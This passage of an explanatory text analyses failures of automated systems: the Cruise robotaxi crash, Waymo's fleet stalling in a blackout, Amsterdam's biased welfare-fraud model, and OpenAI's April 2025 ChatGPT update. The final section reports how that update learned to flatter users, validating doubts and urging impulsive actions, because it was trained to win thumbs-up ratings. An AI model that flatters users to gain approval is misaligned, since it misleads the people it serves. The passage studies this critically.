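
This only loosely resembles Floridi and colleagues' distinction between dysfunction and misfunction, because a car that detects objects poorly in low sun also performs its intended function poorly. Avižienis and colleagues would call many functional insufficiencies faults in the specification. So the meaning of an investigator's report that a car had "no faults" depends on how the investigator defines "fault".

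ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The car copes, and tests confirm it | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Hazardous** | Developers improve the function or restrict its use | Developers search for these situations so that they can deal with them |

Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes finding unknown hazards as a priority. Developers can never show that they have found them all, and they are more likely to miss a situation they think is too strange to test.

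### The collision at Fifth and Market

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a red signal. Cruise (2024) later gave its regulators a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent and a law firm's review of the company's conduct. The table uses Exponent's timeline, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

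| Seconds | On the street | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | Predicts that she will leave the car's lane in time, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane | Has predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but checks only for conflicts with its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's lane |
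| −0.8 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The car is doing 19 mph | Detects "occupied space" ahead, then brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The car hits her, and a front wheel runs over her | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Finds that it is not in an acceptable stopping place, and starts to pull over |
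| 5.8 | Her legs are holding back a wheel | Detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops, having dragged her about 20 feet | Has not recognised that anyone is underneath |

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. A check that monitors the car for malfunctions ended the dragging. It responded to the wheel as it would to a defect, and without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

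The Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the first injury. It is less clear whether the Cruise car could then have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent's figures suggest that it could have, because braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision and the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, which left the software about two seconds to respond. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. If the software waited until she landed in its lane, it had no time to spare, although earlier braking could still have made the impact less severe.

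*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) also criticises the car's earlier behaviour. Its speed more than doubled while the pedestrian was crossing its own lane, although Californian law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a person through such a crash, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". In the terms of ISO 21448, the situation was hazardous and unknown, partly because the people responsible for anticipating such situations had not thought this one worth considering.

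### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, the software chose its response based partly on where the car had been struck. For a frontal collision with a person, it was programmed to make an emergency stop and not move again. For a side impact, which it had inferred in this case, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane at night may be hit from behind and blocks other traffic, including ambulances. San Francisco had complained about such blockages. In August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) warned the state regulator that growing interference from driverless cars would further strain emergency services. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly.

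The car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", defined as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, this need not be the option with the least risk, and here any movement was dangerous.

Two wrong inferences led to the manoeuvre. First, the software inferred a side impact. It located the collision from objects it had tracked just beforehand, mainly with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her, and the lidar could detect only a raised leg. Second, the software misjudged the car's position on the road. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for somewhere to stop further on. The failure to classify her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision rules treated every object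 that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

If the car had located the impact correctly, it would have stayed where it was. But the rule was also weak, because it relied on the sensors when they were least reliable. A person close enough to end up under the car can be hidden from the lidar.

A short wait would have made both wrong inferences harmless. Remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. One of them later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". To use invented numbers, if one in 200 collisions with something other than a vehicle leaves a person under the car, and waiting ten seconds for an operator brings a one in 10,000 chance of another crash, then moving at once endangers 50 trapped people for every additional crash it prevents. Koopman recommends such a wait even if the public dislikes the delay. The dragging was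 therefore a misfunction of the rule by the avoidability test, whatever one concludes about the first impact.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise's conduct after the crash is a separate matter, since complete honesty would not have changed what the car did. The company first rated the crash as minor. A message about the dragging reached its managers' emergency channel at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew about it by the time the company met with officials that morning.

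In those meetings, Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to them. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal road safety agency, and reporters saw a video that did not include it. Cruise was preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed its car for the first impact.

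On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said this was partly because it had failed to disclose that the car moved forward again. The company recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

In its review, the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The finding about intent is therefore one side's account, though the review is harsh on many other points. In Leveson's control model, a regulator depends on reports from the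 company it oversees, and Cruise's reports omitted the fact that mattered most for safety.

### Dark traffic lights

One possible lesson of the Cruise crash is that an uncertain car should stay still and ask a person. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, gave its cars a rule of that kind. It designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software asks a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer.

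On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to human operators for confirmation rose far above normal. The operators fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

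The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totalling at least 53 hours. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

The effects on emergency services are also in dispute. A Waymo representative told the commission in January that its cars had obstructed them in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). SFCTA describes at least three, in which the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

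Judged individually, many of the cars had performed well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

### One car and eight hundred

Waymo's cars shared a limited pool of operators. On an ordinary day, the cars' requests for help come at different times and the pool is large enough, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Human drivers don't depend on a shared pool, because each one decides alone what to do at a junction where the lights are out. The number of people making decisions therefore grows with the number of drivers.

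Suppose that *N* cars are in the area, that each moving car sends *r* requests an hour, and that the operators can answer *m* requests an hour between them. A waiting car sends no new requests. If the operators can't keep up, the queue grows until the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the operators can answer. The number standing still is then

$$W=N-\frac{m}{r}$$

If each moving car sends 1.5 requests an hour and the operators answer 600 an hour (both values are invented), the operators can keep 400 cars moving. A fleet of 300 has almost no queue. Each car the company adds beyond 400 increases the number stopped in the road by one, so in a fleet of 600, 200 cars are stopped and each waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

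Stopped cars can also lengthen the queue. If they make junctions more confusing and the other cars send requests twice as often, the number of stopped cars rises from 200 to 400. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car independently.

The hazard came from the number of cars and dark traffic lights together, so a test of one car would not reveal it. A single dark light was a known situation, and the confirmation rule kept it from being hazardous. ISO 21448's definition refers to the intended functionality "at the vehicle level", and a developer who analyses only the vehicle could classify this situation as safe.

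San Francisco had anticipated part of the problem in an earlier challenge to Waymo's approval, objecting that the approval did not limit fleet size or require Waymo to report incidents of street interference. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars, which largely determines when a queue forms.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule when its service was small and said it was adjusting the rule to its present scale. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now alerts its staff, who can mark a whole area as having lost power so that cars there ask less often. Unlike the rival firms in the Flash Crash, Waymo controlled every car and could change them all. This suggests that much of the harm was avoidable, though operators will also catch fewer mistakes when cars ask less often.

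### Comparisons with human drivers

Both companies defended their cars by citing their overall records. Cruise said that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. With only one injury, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million, so the cars could be much more or much less likely than human drivers to injure pedestrians.

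Waymo has better evidence. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025, and the company says it has "a record of improving road safety". That distance is enough for a useful comparison of common injuries, provided the human figures come from similar streets and count crashes in the same way. It is too short to compare deaths. American traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30 per cent chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone.

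Crash rates also omit some of the harm, such as a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. A fleet could therefore have an excellent crash record and still endanger people who never came near one of its cars.

The choice of human standard also matters when judging a single crash. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian, because people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. It also concluded that an alert driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened. Koopman objects that Exponent switches standards, relying on a computer's precision when the car accelerates towards a person but comparing the car with human reactions when it brakes late.

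### Incidents in 2026

Fleets have since stalled for other reasons. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That would make it a malfunction, unlike the queue in San Francisco, but it had much the same effect on the streets. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again over the 4 July holiday, this time because they had run out of charge.

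A known hazard can also persist after an attempt to correct it. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, which led to restrictions and corrective measures. In November, three more entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, from 11 November, until it shows it has fixed the problem. The order applies only in California, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped its freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

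## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. As with Robodebt in Australia, the accusations put families in debt, and some fell into poverty. The entire government resigned in 2021.

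Amsterdam began designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019, and its officials were determined not to repeat the scandal. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency, reports that a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for spotting possible welfare fraud, was unlawful on human rights grounds. Amsterdam's earlier "Fraud Scorecard" was another warning, because it counted an applicant's education, neighbourhood, gender and parenthood as risk factors. The city tested Smart Check for bias before it affected anyone and corrected the bias it found, but found different biases when it used the model on real applicants.

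Most of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports therefore sent its tests to city staff, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

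### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payment may be delayed during the investigation. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong.

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped for fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million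 euros a year.

The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. A score above 0.56 marked an application as "investigation-worthy". The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to exclude features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score.

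Staff had to review a flagged application before it could be refused. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), explains that one enforcement officer would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would decide.

None of these precautions removed a weakness in the training data. The city admitted that its staff's label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, so the model learned from past staff judgements, which were a proxy for whether someone had made a serious error.

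### The council that said no

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, did not. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates.

City staff first presented the model to the council in late 2021. When the council objected, staff reduced the number of variables and dropped age, but the council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

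The council objected to the profiling of applicants as well as to the mistakes it might cause, so better test results would not have satisfied the council. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at a local association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when someone challenged a decision.

### Three ways to count the wrongly flagged

A group fairness measure compares how a model treats different groups. The city chose the false positive share, which is the share of a group's applicants whom the model wrongly flags. The table applies this and two other measures to Lighthouse's figures for the city's first model, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group.

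| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with nothing to investigate | 530 | 403 |
| Applicants flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ those with nothing to investigate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

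The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures but unfair to Dutch applicants by the third, the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city argued that this rate mainly measured how efficient the predictions were, and that it cared more about spreading the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That is a reasonable choice, but it has an odd consequence. Let *q* be the share of a group with nothing to investigate, *f* its false positive rate, *s* the share flagged and *d* the false discovery rate. Then

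$$\text{false positive share}=q\,f=s\,d$$

If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15 per cent, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged (0.15 ÷ 0.53), and a non-Dutch applicant a 37 per cent chance (0.15 ÷ 0.403). The system would have passed its fairness test, but honest non-Dutch applicants would still have been worse off.

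The equation also shows that if *q* differs between two groups, at least one of *f*, *s* and *d* must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly, so no choice of measure settles whether the model is fair. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse overstates the conflict when it claims that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. *q* came from the judgements of city staff, so part of the difference in *q* between the groups may reflect how staff had treated them.

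### The first bias and its correction

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

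The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team re-weighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. If each Western applicant who needed investigating counts as 1.25 cases and each of the others as 0.83, the Western group has about 50 weighted cases of each kind. Swapping the two weights gives the same balance in the non-Western group. Nationality then no longer predicts whether a case is labelled as needing investigation, so features correlated with nationality are less useful to the model.

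In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In its register entry, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Re-weighting also had side-effects. The gap in false discovery rate grew, as one might expect from the table, because flags on Dutch applicants were already less reliable. Full-time parents with nothing to investigate had already been more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and re-weighting increased that difference. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in writing about a similar danger. Re-weighting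 by nationality might help migrants as a whole while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the re-weighted model, this time with real consequences. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Re-weighted model, in tests | Re-weighted model, in the pilot |
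|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Nearly equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men (by 14%) | Men | Women (by 22%) |

The model also failed in its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations. It increased the number, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those caseworkers flagged.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and reduced false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The site gives no figures for these findings. Lighthouse published its data and code, so its account of the model's performance is easier to check, but its figures also came from the city, whose staff could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results.

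The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. If its rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men instead, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same relative gap. An analysis can therefore be "inconclusive" even when the bias is real, if the pilot is too small to establish it.

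### Why the test results did not carry over

The increase in investigations is the easier part to explain. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the real population. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases needed investigating, and that a score of 0.56 correctly meant a 56 per cent chance. If only 7 per cent of new applications need investigating, the odds for an applicant with the same score are

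$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

which is a chance of about 9 per cent. To mean 56 per cent again, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. The 7 per cent is itself only a count of the people caseworkers flagged, so these numbers are rough, but the direction is clear. Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was probably too low, and that the city could easily have raised it.

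The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The team had chosen the weights to offset a tendency in old cases, and may have overcorrected if that tendency was weaker among new applicants. This could explain the reversal for nationality, but not so easily the reversal for sex, because the team had not re-weighted the data by sex.

The applicants or the people judging them may also have changed. During the tests, an expert's opinion that an application needed investigating had no effect on the applicant, but in the pilot it did. Because the label was so open to interpretation, staff could have judged similar applications differently. In *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025) note that when the technical and social parts of such a system meet the real world, they can produce behaviour that nobody foresaw in the design phase, though it remains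 a hypothesis that this happened with Smart Check.

Amsterdam had some warning that re-weighting might work less well than hoped. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office (CBS), describes a project done in close consultation with the city's executive. A researcher on the project concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

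### A successful trial or a bad idea

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

One reading is that the trial served its purpose. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to see whether the model would work and did not insist that it must. The city looked for bias, published what it was doing, and stopped the pilot after a few months, whereas the accusations in the childcare scandal went on for six years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks that progress in this area requires trial and error, and that somebody has to bear the consequences of the errors.

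But that burden fell on welfare applicants, whose representatives had asked the city not to run the experiment. De Koning and others on the team also wanted to continue, for perhaps another 12 months. The trial ended because a politician thought he could not defend a biased algorithm, so it worked as a safeguard only because someone outside the project had the power to stop it. The elected city council had little such power at the start, since officials told its members about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

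De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

The pilot is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because it tested one model with a threshold that was probably wrong. A better-calibrated model might have cut investigations as planned. But De Zwart's and the Participation Council's arguments would still apply to a model that performed well, so another year of refinement could not have settled the disagreement.

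### Compared with what?

The two readings also lead to different answers on avoidability, the test of whether a comparable design could do the same job without the harm. If the job is to choose applications for investigation, the obvious comparison is caseworkers. They also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so returning to them did not avoid the kind of bias that appeared in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to the old process "a bit like no decision". Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

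There are some reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers. A model applies the same bias to every application, whereas different caseworkers' prejudices may partly cancel out, and an applicant can at least ask a caseworker for reasons. But in Amsterdam the caseworkers' errors had not cancelled out, and the city discovered this only because it was building a model. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the old process discriminatory.

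Smart Check can also be compared with a better version of itself. The extra investigations were probably avoidable, since the city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has shown that the bias was avoidable too. The city could have learned more by having staff examine a random sample of new applications, including ones that neither the model nor a caseworker had flagged. This would have shown how many applications had errors, and in which groups, but it would also have meant scrutinising more people who had done nothing wrong.

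If the goal is instead to keep people out of debt, some alternatives don't involve suspecting anyone. Amsterdam already has one for people on welfare who also earn money. They used to fill in a paper declaration and send a payslip, which was stressful and prone to error. The Algorithm Register describes a tool that retrieves their income data from a national information service, so they no longer need the form. The tool helps people already on benefits, not new applicants, so it could not replace Smart Check entirely. But it prevents some of the same debts by preventing the mistakes that lead to them.

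Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, also suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. She considers it almost impossible to rule out discrimination in algorithms completely, partly because one can only really establish it after it has happened. A city that insisted on certainty would therefore have to reject every version of Smart Check, as well as the caseworkers.

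### What the authorities have done since

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists safeguards against such bias. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The second check may not help much with the bias the city had measured, which was in choosing whom to investigate, not in the final decision. The draft mentions the Smart Check analysis only in a note about possibly adding a reference to it. In the draft, the city also promises lower fines, shorter repayment periods for accidental debts, and a clearer distinction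 between mistakes and deliberate abuse.

National law limits how far the city can go with this, because it obliges municipalities to punish some errors. But the city may have more discretion than officials use. A government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) reports that the Labour Inspectorate found municipalities do not always use their discretion over welfare applications.

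Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in 2024. The rules for its successor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) bar former members from appointment, so the people who had opposed Smart Check from the start cannot advise on whatever comes next.

Elsewhere in the Netherlands, automated risk selection continues. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies need no special law for it, as long as people face consequences only after meaningful human involvement and the bodies follow certain safeguards, including investigating and addressing the risk of discrimination. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed public service bodies and interviewed staff at eleven of them. These bodies generally had not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination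 when developing and managing their tools, and some were still working out which tools they had. Only 42 per cent of the bodies answered the full survey, so the findings are indicative, but Amsterdam seems to have been unusually careful.

Many of the bodies also believed that selecting a person does not affect how an official then handles the file. Even if that is true, impartial officials will still investigate more innocent people from one group if the software selects more of them, which is the concern behind Amsterdam's fairness measure.

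In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling and for public bodies to stop using it in the meantime. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work. De Zwart had proposed using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amsterdam has moved slightly in that direction. Since July 2025 it has used an algorithm, listed in Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, to identify qualifying requests for local tax relief. An official still makes the final decision, and people have to apply before the software can help them.

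## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Amsterdam stopped its pilot because the model failed the city's own tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that had done well in nearly all of the company's tests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, praise them or validate what they say, whether or not they are right.

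### Training with a reward

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. In early 2025 its main model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains an update:

1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing.
2. They train it further on good answers written by people or by other models.
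3. They give it a prompt, let it write answers, and score each answer with several reward signals.
4. They adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Repeating the last two steps many times is called reinforcement learning. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. In simplified form, an answer's total score is a weighted sum of these signals, like a post's score in Facebook's news feed, and people choose the weights in both cases. But these weights change what the model writes, whereas Facebook's only sorted posts that other people had written.

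Some signals come from human ratings. People can't rate every answer the model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings. A high score from the second model means the answer resembles ones people have liked. Approval is a proxy for helpfulness, and it is least reliable when people ask for advice on matters they can't judge themselves.

### The thumbs-up signal

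OpenAI meant the update to make ChatGPT's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish how much weight each signal carried, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

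An example with invented ratings shows how this could happen. A user plans to leave a steady job and spend their savings on opening a café, and asks ChatGPT for its opinion. In one answer, ChatGPT asks how many months of rent the savings would cover. In the other, it calls the plan brave and brilliant.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
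| User's own rating six months later | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Score with 20% of the weight on thumbs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Score with 40% of the weight on thumbs | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have more than a third of the weight. Suppose two teams each propose moving 20 per cent of the weight from the primary signal to one that favours agreeable answers. Each change passes when tested alone because the candid answer still scores higher. When OpenAI combines them, 40 per cent of the weight has moved and the flattering answer scores higher.

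The rating after six months does not affect either score. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the later rating replaced the thumbs rating and carried 40 per cent of the weight, the candid answer would win by 0.80 to 0.48. But such ratings arrive slowly, few people would give them, and they depend partly on whether the café was lucky.

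### The tests it passed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. It ran the model on standard question sets covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experts chatted with the model. Safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do, but also included questions about topics such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

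None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward signal, because thumbs-up clicks were one of its measures. In the café example, the flattering model would get 90 per cent approval and the candid one 50, so the flattering model would win the test for the same reason that training had produced it. A small test can also miss rare harm. If an update did serious harm to one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of those harmed. The same update would seriously harm 5,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

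Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good results, and released the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

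The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On OpenAI's forum, a user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that ChatGPT was calling people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also, more dangerously, been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

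### What flattery does to people

Nobody ran an experiment on the update itself during those few days. Researchers have instead built flattering chatbots and compared them with alternatives. Their results depend heavily on the alternative they chose.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 existing models, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Across 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

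The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side or did not. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the others did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends (0.22 to 0.75). When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

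These differences probably overstate the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot was not neutral. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, that chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore measured the effects of praise and criticism together.

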